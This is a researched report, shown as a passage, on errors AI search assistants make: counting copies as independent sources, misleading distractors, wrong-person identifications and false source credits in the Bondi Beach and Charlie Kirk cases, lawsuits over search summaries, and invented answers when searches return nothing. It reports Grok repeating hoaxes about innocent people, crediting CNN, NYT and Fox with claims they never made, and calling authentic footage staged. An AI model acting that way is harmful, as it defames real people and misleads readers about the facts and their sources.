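Llama and phi4 treated copies from three outlets much like three independent reports, and the note saying that all three reprinted one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report. Gemini Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Anyone can reword a story, so varied wording is poor evidence of separate reporting.

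Gemini Pro also overcorrected in response to the note. Three copies of one story provide about as much evidence as one report, so a model that counted sources properly would have accepted around 64% of the claims. Gemini Pro accepted none, and it also rejected every *true* claim about the invented people. A warning about copied sources can therefore make a model reject accurate news.

These are older models, and the claims came in news reports. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, included social media accounts among the sources. They gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product, attributed each table to a made-up source, and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Nearly all the models favoured tables attributed to government agencies and newspapers over those attributed to private individuals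 and social media users.

Repetition reversed that preference. When two social media accounts each supplied the same table, all 13 models favoured it over a government agency's table, an average shift of about 34 points. The shift was still 30 points when one account supplied the table twice. But when the researchers printed the table once and listed both accounts above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table. Repeating the table had much more influence than the number of accounts supporting it.

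Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, and their results seem to conflict. The model accepted none of the false claims that one outlet repeated three times, yet repetition by one account swayed it against a government source. This may be because Metales and colleagues asked whether a single claim was true, while Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two claims.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. That helped, but usually didn't fully restore the original preferences. Additional training worked better. In one small model, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% when combined with an instruction to consider the sources. A developer who can't retrain the model could list each repeated post once, followed by the accounts that shared it.

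### Removing copies before the model reads them

Metales and colleagues tested a similar repair, which groups copies into chains and shows the model only the earliest report in each chain. They inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles. Without the repair, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims, depending on how the copies were produced. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies kept the original wording, 14% when a language model had reworded them, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The repair also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

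Ordinary text matching found none of the reworded copies, so the researchers added a test based on names, dates, numbers and quotations. If *E*(*o*) is the set of such items in the earlier report and *E*(*r*) the set in the later one, then:

novelty = (items in *E*(*r*) that are missing from *E*(*o*)) ÷ (all items in *E*(*r*))

A later report with a novelty below 0.4 counts as a copy. The test caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked the same source, because the journalists usually added new names and figures.

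The test would need changes before it could work on short posts. In "Mill Road Bridge closed" and "Mill Road Bridge reopened", the test counts only the name, which is the same in both, so the second post has a novelty of 0. The system would treat the reopening as a copy and show only the earlier post. The test also automatically gives a novelty of 0 to texts with nothing to count, such as "Traffic moving again at last". Metales and colleagues acknowledge that two reports with the same names can make opposite claims, and on a feed one of those reports will often be the correction.

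Requiring two separate sources also gives limited protection against copied falsehoods. The text matcher recognised 92% of lightly edited copies. If someone circulates ten, the chance that the matcher misses at least one, which then looks like a second source, is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. In a simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources let through 57% of the copied falsehoods. It also rejected every true claim that had only one source, as true claims often do early in a news event.

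### Four kinds of misleading document

Hu and colleagues designed a benchmark, TREKBENCH-CTRL, in which choosing the newest document isn't enough. It contains 144 questions about changing facts, such as the record for the most Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. Each question comes with a fixed set of documents that includes the evidence needed to answer it, plus up to 20 distractors.

| Distractor | Example | Why it misleads |
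|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied on four wins | True only until February 2024 |
| Off-target | Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists | Answers a narrower question |
| Republished | The Coyne and Ghenea claim, with a 2026 date | Old claim, new timestamp |
| Fabricated | John Hanes has the record, with six wins | Never true |

The outdated and off-target documents are real web pages. The researchers looked for off-target pages that were newer than the correct evidence and that a model might mistake for updates. They made the republished documents by changing their dates, and the fabricated ones by having a language model change as few words as possible in a correct document.

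The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two models lost compared with when they read only the correct evidence. With only that evidence, both scored about 70%. In the "filtered" columns, the model first chose which documents to keep, then answered from those.

| Distractors | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, filtered | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated only | 6.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
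| Outdated and off-target | 15.3 | 18.1 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| All four kinds, web domains visible | 27.8 | 13.2 | 27.1 | 11.1 |
| All four kinds, web domains hidden | 36.8 | 27.8 | 35.4 | 27.1 |

GPT-5.4-mini lost nearly six times as much accuracy in the hardest setting as with outdated documents alone. The amount of text doesn't explain the gap, because all the settings used roughly the same number of distractors. In a separate check, raising the number of outdated documents from five to 20 made no significant difference.

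The prompt probably contributed to the losses. The models were instructed to use the documents' dates to find the latest value that still held, without any warning that a document might be unreliable. A model that follows those instructions closely will tend to choose a republished claim. Repetition may also have contributed, since each question could have five fabricated documents, and the instructions for writing them allowed all five to give the same wrong answer.

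Filtering recovered about half of GPT-5.4-mini's lost accuracy when the web domains were visible, but only a quarter when they were hidden. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can judge documents fairly well when asked to, but make little use of that ability otherwise. The filtering prompt's wording may also have helped, because it told the model to discard untrustworthy information and the answering prompt did not. Filtering made both models slightly worse when the distractors were only outdated and off-target pages. The paper gives conflicting results for a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash. In one table, filtering improves accuracy on the two hardest settings, and in another it makes accuracy much worse.

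Two people checked 30 of the questions and could still identify the right answer to all of them. But Hu and colleagues can't rule out that the distractors they generated made some of the other questions unanswerable.

### Source cues on a feed

The timestamp swap described earlier lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. When Hu and colleagues instead swapped the web domains of correct and misleading documents, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. The republished and fabricated documents originally had deliberately absurd domains, such as "totally real news" and "trust me sources", which the swap gave to the correct documents. A careful human reader would distrust those domains too, so part of the drop reflects sensible caution. Still, the models could have compared the documents' claims with one another, and that comparison rarely outweighed a suspicious domain name.

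A feed has few labels as useful as these. Every post on X comes from the same domain, so X is more like the hidden-domain setting, where the losses were largest. Preferring newspapers over social media doesn't help either when every search result is a social media post. The remaining cues are the account's name, its followers, its check mark and the time of posting. All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured sources with a larger audience, including accounts with more followers. But a large following doesn't make a claim true, anyone can pay for a check mark, and a repost of an old claim gets a new timestamp.

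Neither study tested posts from a real feed. An account's history or the replies beneath a post might give a model better evidence than a web domain does, if the model fetches them.

### The Bondi Beach case

Grok made several kinds of errors about the Bondi Beach attack of 14 December 2025 within hours. In the best-documented one, it misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, the bystander who disarmed one of the gunmen, as Edward Crabtree. The times below come from Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* and an analysis by the Australian news site Crikey, which Startup Daily carried.

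| Sydney time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:45 p.m. | Al Ahmed disarms the gunman |
| About 7:45 p.m. | Footage of the rescue is circulating on X |
| 9:46 p.m. | The fake article naming Crabtree is on X |
| By about 11 p.m. | The television network 7News has named al Ahmed, and experts have called the site fake |
| 12:20 a.m. | Nathan Ruser, an analyst, warns on X that the Crabtree story is AI-generated disinformation |
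| 12:25 a.m. | Grok names Crabtree in a reply for the first time |
| 4 a.m. | Grok is still repeating the name at times |

Grok's first false reply came more than an hour after 7News had broadcast the right name, so a lack of confirmed information doesn't explain it. A search for the newest *original* report might have found the right name, but people were still repeating the Crabtree story, and those posts had later timestamps than the broadcast.

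Grok may have got the story from a user rather than a search. According to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*, a user who disliked a viral post praising al Ahmed asked for the hero's "real name", and Grok correctly replied that it was Ahmed. A second user then gave it the contents of the fake article, and Grok switched to Crabtree. It added that the prime minister had visited him and that he was in line for a bravery award. If that account is right, a better search engine wouldn't have prevented the error, because the false text was already in the conversation.

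Other users included the name in their questions. One replied to a post about al Ahmed that the hero was really Crabtree, then asked Grok, "who's edward crabtree?" A keyword search for that name will mostly find posts that contain it, including the hoax and its copies. A news report that names only al Ahmed won't match, so the model has to search for the event to find it, with a query such as "Bondi gunman disarmed".

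Grok's replies then became further posts, which people used to contradict accounts of al Ahmed's bravery. A reader could see a news article, dozens of posts and an AI assistant all giving the same name, although *n* in the earlier formula was still 1. Crikey doubted that Grok's version travelled far, since most people who asked seemed to want support for what they already believed.

Indicator found 358 Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate, about the rescuer's identity between 14 and 16 December. On the day of the attack, more than 11% of all notes written were on that subject. Yet Grok returned to the false name hours after calling the story fake. It even mentioned Crabtree to someone asking about creating a children's book. Full Fact similarly found that several chatbots repeated other false claims both before and after it published corrections.

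Checking the fake article itself would have revealed several problems that comparing it with the Crabtree replies would not. The site was newly registered and had only one other article, and its name resembled that of The Daily Aus, a real outlet. The story also described Karen Webb as the state's police commissioner, a post she had already left.

Other errors that night don't have such a clear origin. When shown an image of al Ahmed, Grok cited CNN and identified him as an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days, according to The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), an AFP report. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* (2025) adds that Grok claimed the man's family and the Times of Israel had confirmed his identity. This is identity misattribution. CNN may well have reported accurately on the hostage, but that wouldn't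 show he was the man in the picture.

Grok also rejected authentic footage. AAP's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reports that Grok mistook the rescue video for an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree and described a branch falling and damaging a parked car. Grok suggested that the video might be staged, and X users attached a note calling its reply misleading. It mistook another scene from the attack for footage of Cyclone Alfred, which had struck Australia earlier that year, and corrected itself only after a user pressed it to look again.

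Grok made the same kind of error about a survivor, calling a genuine photograph of his bloodied face "staged" or "fake". Some users shared that reply and falsely claimed that he was an actor. The disinformation monitor NewsGuard also found people sharing an AI-generated picture of somebody painting the blood onto his face, The Star reports. xAI sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" when AFP asked for comment.

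Whoever wrote the Crabtree article meant to deceive people, though not necessarily an AI assistant. Others may plant false posts for assistants to find. Removing copies makes this deception harder, but Metales and colleagues found no defence against sources that agree on a false claim without copying each other. Such sources look independent, so counting them gives the wrong answer even when the system detects every copy.

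### Jokes and memes

The 2024 news summaries that named the wrong shooter also contained errors that came from jokes. Musk had promoted the feature as a way to sum up what millions of users were posting. After the attempt on Trump's life, one Grok headline said that Vice President Kamala Harris had been shot. The Wall Street Journal traced this to sarcastic posts about President Biden, who had earlier mixed up her name with Trump's. Another headline was a question about whether the victim was an actor from *Home Alone 2*. People on X had been joking about Trump's brief part in that film. A few weeks earlier, Grok had named California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as the winner of a presidential debate he wasn't in.

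Removing copies wouldn't have prevented the Harris headline if many people had made the same joke separately, because their posts would have been independent but still not reports of a shooting. The error also differs from faithful repetition, because Grok turned sarcasm into a claim that the posters never made. The summaries carried a notice that Grok could make mistakes, but it didn't help readers tell which headlines were wrong.

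Grok 4 made a similar error about itself in July 2025. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet. xAI said, in a statement that Willison quotes, that the search had picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The meme was based on real events earlier that month, when Grok 3 posted antisemitic messages and used that name for itself. The meme posts were recent and numerous, and some quoted Grok accurately. Both simple rules would have favoured them, although none of them answered the question.

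xAI fixed the problem by changing the model's standing instructions. For questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text said that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

That instruction stops the model from searching the feed on one subject, where the developer can supply the answer in advance, but it doesn't help the model recognise a joke. Nobody can supply an answer in advance about a shooting that happened an hour ago, so the assistant still has to search the posts and work out which are serious.

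## Wrong-person answers and false source credits

An assistant can connect even a serious, original and up-to-date post to the wrong person. Suppose a neighbour posts that Anna Berg has won a teaching prize. If a user asks about a different Anna Berg, a dentist, and the assistant says she won the prize, it has made an identity misattribution. If the assistant picks the right Anna Berg but says the local newspaper reported the news, when only the neighbour did, it has made a source misattribution.

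Either error can happen without the other. If the newspaper did cover the teacher's prize, a wrong answer about the dentist can link to an accurate article. A reader who checks only that the article mentions Anna Berg's prize may not notice that it is about a different Anna Berg.

### How two people become one

A keyword search matches names as strings of letters, so searching for "Anna Berg" returns posts about every Anna Berg. A semantic search can add posts that don't contain the exact name.

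Posts often leave out the details that would distinguish people with the same name. A news report usually gives a person's age, town and job, but someone posting for friends doesn't need to explain which Anna they mean. A photograph might show which person it is, but only if the assistant reads images.

The model then writes one answer from the whole batch. If one post mentions Anna Berg's teaching prize and another mentions a different Anna Berg's dental practice, the model can merge them into "a dentist who has also won a prize for teaching". The posts don't contradict this, since a dentist can teach. Most facts about two strangers are compatible in this way, so checking only for contradictions will seldom reveal the error.

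Short names make the matching worse. Cogotti (2026), in *Noësis*, describes a system that answers questions about broadcast archives. In one case, a two-letter abbreviation matched four unrelated collections, and the system then excluded the only collection that held the answer. Cogotti's fix counts a short name as support for a longer match, but never as enough for a match on its own.

The system also labels passages with their source and tells the model never to present one source's data as another's. In 48 test runs, some involving a character name that occurred in more than one programme, no answer included material from the wrong programme. The tests were small, and the product belongs to Cogotti's own company. A broadcast archive also has an advantage over a feed, because each transcript belongs to a known programme. A post comes from a known account, but no label shows which Anna Berg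 it is about.

### Twenty people with one name

An example shows how much a second detail helps. Suppose twenty people share the name in a post, which describes exactly one of them, and each is equally likely to be that person. If the assistant finds a profile of one of the twenty by name alone, the chance that it has the right person is 5%.

Now suppose the post mentions a city and the profile gives the same one. The right person's profile would match with probability 0.9, since people move and profiles go out of date. Any other person's would match with probability 0.1. Then:

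P(right person, given the city match) = (1/20 × 0.9) ÷ (1/20 × 0.9 + 19/20 × 0.1) = 0.32

The match makes this profile six times more likely to be the right one, but the assistant is still about twice as likely to be wrong as right.

An employer match is worth much more. Assume that it has probability 0.8 for the right person and 0.01 for anyone else. It is easier to combine the two details as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

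odds = 1/19 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.8 ÷ 0.01) = 1/19 × 9 × 80 ≈ 38

Odds of 38 to 1 are a probability of 97%.

| What matches the post | Chance that the profile is the right person's |
|---|---|
| Name only | 5% |
| Name and city | 32% |
| Name and employer | 81% |
| Name, city and employer | 97% |
| Name and employer, but the city differs | 32% |

In the last row, a detail that doesn't fit lowers the probability from 81% to 32%. Such mismatches are easy to overlook in practice, and an assistant that counts only the matches will be far too confident.

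The 97% also depends on the two details being independent. If nearly everyone at that employer lives in the same city, a matching city adds almost nothing once the employer matches, and the figure stays near 81%.

The chance of having the right person also depends on how many people share the name, which a search can hide. According to Grok's description of its own settings in 2025, user search returned three accounts. A model that treats those three as the only candidates would calculate an 82% chance after matching the city, but with twenty candidates the chance is 32%. With 200 candidates, it is only 78% even after matching both city and employer.

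The calculation also assumes that the right answer is among the candidates. For DW's *Fact check* (2025), journalists showed Grok an AI-generated picture of a burning aircraft hangar and asked where and when it was taken. Grok connected it to incidents at an airfield in Salisbury, Denver International Airport and an airport in Ho Chi Minh City. Accidents or fires had happened at those places, but the picture showed none of them. A search for the best match will nearly always produce one, so an assistant also needs to allow for the possibility that no candidate is right.

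How certain an identification needs to be depends on the claim. At 97%, about one identification in 39 is wrong. That may be acceptable for a teaching prize, but it is a poor standard for naming a murder suspect.

### The Charlie Kirk case

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University in Orem. Thousands of posts soon named the killer as Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah. The real Michael Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto and was there at the time. He learned of the rumour when his daughter rang him.

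The false claim that Mallinson shot Charlie Kirk apparently began with an X account called Fox 11 Reno, according to *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune. The account had no connection with the Fox station in Nevada. Until late 2024 it had used another name and posted only in Spanish, and it seems to have existed to earn advertising money by drawing visitors to a fake news site. Mallinson apparently resembled a man police briefly detained after the shooting.

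Other users repeated the claim and gave "Fox" as their source. One such accusation got nearly 3 million views. Strangers sent Mallinson abusive messages on Facebook, and he tried to remove himself from social media, although he used it in his work advocating for people with a rare form of arthritis.

Grok repeated the name in some replies, writing once that Mallinson "was apprehended at the scene". In others it called the connection unconfirmed or discredited. When users asked whether the rumour was true, one reply began "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" and named Mallinson as the alleged suspect. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) points out that none of the three had reported that. The New York Times had interviewed Mallinson, who told it where he was.

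That reply contains both errors. Naming Mallinson is identity misattribution, and it also looks like faithful repetition, because the hoax already included his name. The namesake arithmetic would not have prevented the mistake, since no Michael Mallinson shot Kirk. Searching hard for the right Michael Mallinson would only have made an assistant more confident that an innocent man was the shooter. But checking where he lived would have shown that he was a retired banker in Toronto, not a Democrat from Utah.

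Crediting CNN, The New York Times and Fox News is source misattribution. The Fox credit probably came from users who were already citing "Fox" because of an impostor's account name. An accurate answer would have said that posts on X attributed the claim to Fox. The other two credits are harder to explain, but a post may have listed all three outlets, or the model may have added famous names to a claim it treated as widely reported. The credits made one hoax appear to have the backing of three newsrooms. In the earlier arithmetic, three independent reports were enough to raise the probability of a doubtful claim from 10% to 75%.

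CBS News found 10 Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before officials released the name of Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from southern Utah. It did not say how many of the ten named Mallinson. The error rate is unknown because nobody has published how many replies Grok wrote about the suspect. Grok eventually posted that it had identified the wrong person, but the wrong name and face were already circulating on X.

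Grok gave users conflicting answers even after Utah's governor announced the correct name, Tyler Robinson. It told one user that Robinson was a registered Republican and others that he was a nonpartisan voter. Voter records showed no party affiliation. CBS News doesn't give a cause, but the name is common enough that the Republican registration could belong to somebody else.

CBS News also found a dozen replies from the day after the killing in which Grok gave the stale answer that Kirk was alive. Even an assistant that was fully up to date could have named the wrong suspect.

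Google made a different identity error about the same event. Hunter Kozak was the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shooting. Late the next evening, a Google search for Kozak's name produced an AI Overview (a summary that sometimes appears above the search results) that wrongly described him as the FBI's person of interest. By the following morning, the same search no longer produced the error.

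The summary gave Kozak another person's role, an error that could happen without anyone sharing his name. He was part of the story, and pages about the killing would mention him close to the hunt for a suspect. Google said that its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context. Checking his city and employer would not have caught the error, because both would have been correct.

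### Three disputes over search summaries

The best evidence on how these errors arise comes from lawsuits, which make documents public. The three lawsuits below concern search engines whose summaries drew on web pages. Social media posts usually contain less identifying detail than web pages, so a system that relies on posts has less information for telling people apart.

**Ashley MacIsaac**, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, sued Google in February 2026. He alleged that an AI Overview had falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. He has said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, a Canadian Press report.

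In December 2025 MacIsaac said that the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia had cancelled his concert after seeing the summary. The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac sought $1.5 million, but a notice filed on 29 July 2026 ended the suit without giving a reason, as Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. No court tested his claims. If he is right about the error's origin, the system treated two men as one because they shared a surname and a region, which is weaker evidence than the name and city in the calculation above.

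**Battle v. Microsoft.** Jeffery Battle, of Laurel, Maryland, sued Microsoft in July 2023. He alleged that its Bing search engine and Copilot chatbot confused him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist whose first name differs only in the order of two letters. The law firm BCLP quotes his complaint, which says that the Bing summary linked to the other man's Wikipedia page.

If the complaint is accurate, the link led to a real page about someone else's real conviction. Software that checks whether a cited page contains the claim could miss this error unless it also checks whom the page is about.

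In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland did not decide whether the summary was false or defamatory. The judge sent the dispute to private arbitration and paused the lawsuit because Battle had held a Microsoft account since 2003, and its terms of service required arbitration.

**The Munich publishers.** This is the only one of the three cases in which a court examined the summaries themselves. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a Munich regional court considered two AI Overviews about a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. Both came from searches in January for the shop's name with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested.

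One overview stated that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" Medienverlag24. The other linked the publisher to Medienverlag24 and a further company through subscription traps. "Verlag" means publisher, so the two names share a common trade word and a number, just as two unrelated British firms could both use "Books" and "24".

The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered nothing specific against it. The court found that none of the linked pages connected them to those companies. The first page, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers. The summary had mistakenly linked the publishers to the other companies with "also known as", so it attributed those companies' alleged conduct to the publishers and cited a source that had never accused them.

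According to the overview, the company often changed names and web addresses to make itself harder to identify. The different names in the search results should have suggested that there were several companies, but the system treated them as one and turned the extra names into a further accusation.

Google argued that readers could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because the overview was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to check. It treated the overviews as Google's own statements and held Google directly responsible for them. The court also reasoned that Google could compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone who wrote them, and that the publishers could not sue those writers over a claim they had never made.

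The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar text. A later overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm that came up in similar contexts, so the system could distinguish the two, at least by then.

The court barred Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused to ban a statement that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because they hadn't shown it was false. The ruling was an interim injunction, which required less proof than a full trial would. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Connor (2026) reported it in June in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

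### How a claim gets the wrong source

The Munich overview shows one way a false credit can arise. An assistant may link to a page because its subject is close to that of the answer, even if the page doesn't support what the answer says. Liu and colleagues' distinction between retrieving, citing and using a page helps explain this, since an assistant can cite a page without having used it to write the sentence.

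Assistants can also repeat a false credit from a post, as Grok may have done with "Fox". Many posts are second-hand and say that a newspaper or an official has announced something. If the assistant cites the newspaper and leaves out the post, it turns "a stranger says the paper reported this" into "the paper reported this". To catch this error, someone has to check the newspaper as well as the post's author, because the post did say what the assistant found in it.

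Others can share or imitate an outlet's name, just as they can a person's. Fox News, the Fox station in Nevada and the fake Fox 11 Reno all have "Fox" in their names. The name therefore only narrows the possible sources, and identifying the right one requires checking the account's handle, history or official website.

Republished articles cause a milder version of the problem. The New York Times wrote the report on Mallinson that appeared in The Salt Lake Tribune. A link to the Tribune supports the facts, but an answer that said the Tribune had interviewed Mallinson would credit the wrong newsroom.

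Sometimes a false source credit has no apparent origin. James Keene, an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over several AI Overviews. His complaint alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

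If they are, the words "according to Wikipedia" did particular damage, because they made a false claim about a living man sound like something readers could look up, and many would have felt no need to.

### Measured rates in news answers

Two studies from early 2025 measured source errors in answers about news. They asked different questions, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

The US-based Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and tested whether they could identify the sources. DW reports that the tools failed in 60% of cases. Perplexity did best, failing 37% of the time, while Grok answered 94% of the queries incorrectly. The researchers also found that tools invented links and cited reprinted or copied versions of articles.

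In the test, each tool started with a passage and had to find its publisher. An assistant that writes from a retrieved page already has the address, so these figures don't mean that 60% of the links under ordinary answers are wrong. The test is closer to what happens when somebody pastes an unattributed quotation into a post and asks where it came from, which is a common question on X.

The results on confidence matter more for everyday use, because a user could not have relied on ChatGPT's tone to tell correct credits from wrong ones. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 excerpts, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Even if all 15 warnings came with wrong answers, 119 wrong answers had no warning.

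In a test closer to normal use, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current news, with BBC articles as sources. It found significant problems in 51% of the answers, and 19% of all answers introduced factual errors. Of the quotations, 13% were altered or missing from the cited article.

The last figure is the best measure here of source misattribution. It is a share of quotations, so it can't be subtracted from the 51% or added to the 19%. A false quotation can misrepresent both the person quoted and the newspaper credited with reporting it. The BBC study did not include Grok.

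Both studies are well over a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models behind these products, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often today's assistants fail. Newer figures for Google's summaries are less precise. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, an article on the Munich ruling, cites an analysis that found inaccuracies in about 10% of AI Overviews. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a study that found the overviews included facts their cited sources did not support.

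A low score on one of those measurements doesn't guarantee a low score on the other. An overview can state a true fact and link to a page that never mentions it. It can also link to a page that supports every word and still be about the wrong man, as Battle's complaint describes. An error rate for posts would also need to record whether the assistant credited the account that wrote the post or the source the post claimed to quote, a distinction that news studies can mostly ignore.

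## Invented answers when the search finds nothing useful

Sometimes the search finds no post that even seems to answer the question. The assistant should then decline to answer, or answer only the part it can support. Language models often guess instead, and the answer is a fabrication if the guess is false.

Mill Road Bridge can illustrate four versions of the problem:

| What the search finds | Question | Sound answer | Typical error |
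|---|---|---|---|
| No posts | "What has the highway authority posted about the bridge today?" | The search found no posts from the authority today | A summary of posts that the model never saw |
| Only posts that don't answer the question, such as complaints about queues | "Why is the bridge closed?" | Posts mention the closure but give no reason | A plausible reason, such as flooding |
| Posts that answer part of it, such as one blaming a lorry crash | "Why did the bridge close, and when will it reopen?" | One post blames a lorry crash, and none gives a reopening time | The crash, plus an invented time |
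| Posts about repairs, when the question has a false premise | "Why is the city demolishing the bridge?" | Posts describe repairs, and none mentions demolition | An explanation of the demolition |

If flooding did close the bridge, the guess would be unsupported but not fabricated, and the reader could not tell which it was.

### When no posts come back

The best-documented live case comes from Nous Research, whose AI agent, Hermes Agent, searches X through xAI's tool. Nous Research warns in its manual that Grok may still answer from trained-in knowledge when date or account limits exclude every post. The reply can read like a summary of what an account has been posting, even though the search returned none of its posts. This description comes from Nous Research, not xAI, and includes no figures for how often this happens.

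Hermes Agent marks such replies with a flag called "degraded". The rule is:

degraded = (a date or account limit is set) and (no listed sources) and (no inline links)

If a developer limits the search to the highway authority's account and the reply has no sources, the flag is set, and the agent should treat the answer as unsourced.

The flag is not set when the developer has put no limits on the search. Nous Research treats an unsourced reply to an unrestricted search as an ordinary answer, so somebody who asks "Is the bridge open?" can get an invented reply without a warning. Any citation also prevents the flag from being set. Since xAI's full list of sources includes pages that the model examined but did not use, one irrelevant post may suppress the warning.

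The flag can also appear when matching posts exist. According to the manual, people who log in with an X or Grok subscription instead of a paid developer key get answers without citations, so any limited search through that login would trigger the flag.

Even a search that truly returns nothing doesn't prove that nobody posted. The developer may have misspelt the account's name or chosen too narrow a date range. Nous Research also reports an *index gap*, in which some accounts that post regularly are intermittently missing from search results. It recommends trying again after a few minutes or reading the account's timeline directly. In all of these cases, an assistant can accurately say "I found no posts from the authority today", but it may be wrong if it says that the authority hasn't posted.

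When a search doesn't find the answer, models sometimes say that the thing asked about didn't happen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system that was asked how much money a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. An assistant searching social media would make the same mistake if it found no posts mentioning casualties and answered that there were no casualties.

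### When the posts don't contain the answer

Software can easily detect an empty result, but it is less able to detect when ten posts about the right bridge all fail to answer the question. Leung and colleagues also asked their system which stock exchange listed a particular company. None of the passages named an exchange, but some mentioned New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange".

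Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, offer a test for whether retrieved texts contain enough information to answer a question. The texts are sufficient if a plausible answer follows from them, and insufficient if their information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The test needs only the question and the texts, not the correct answer, so a developer could run it before the assistant replies. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the test to 115 examples, its labels matched human labels on 93% of them.

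In 52 of those examples the texts were insufficient. The table shows how five models responded to them.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 29 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 26 | 21 |

All five abstained more often than they answered wrongly, but most still guessed wrong on a large share of the questions. On three larger sets of benchmark questions, wrong answers often outnumbered abstentions when the texts were insufficient, especially for questions that required combining several facts.

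Search results also made the models less likely to abstain overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without search results and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Good search results should lower the rate by replacing abstentions with correct answers, but some abstentions became wrong answers instead. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all makes a model more confident.

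Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, wrote that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no retrieved text to 66.1% with insufficient text. These widely repeated figures are easy to misread. They apply only to that model, which the paper lists as Gemma 2 27B, and not to language models in general or even the larger Gemini models in the same tests. The two percentages also seem to cover different sets of questions, because the paper's charts show results without search for the whole set and separate out the insufficient cases only for results with search. On the 52 hand-labelled examples, Gemma was wrong 35% of the time.

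Abstaining whenever the texts are insufficient would prevent many errors, but it would also discard correct answers. In the larger tests, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think that most of these answers came from knowledge learned in training, though some questions had only two possible answers, which made guessing easier. Neither training nor guessing is likely to help with a question about why a bridge closed this morning, because the closure is too recent to be in the training data and could have many causes.

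### An instruction to abstain

A developer can tell the model to abstain when the texts don't contain the answer. Setiawan (2026) tested this instruction on three small models in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, using the same questions with different sets of five passages.

In the missing-evidence version, all five passages ranked highly in the search but lacked the answer. In the misleading version, one of the five gave a wrong answer. For example, Setiawan changed a singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest of the passage intact. He could make a clean substitution for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

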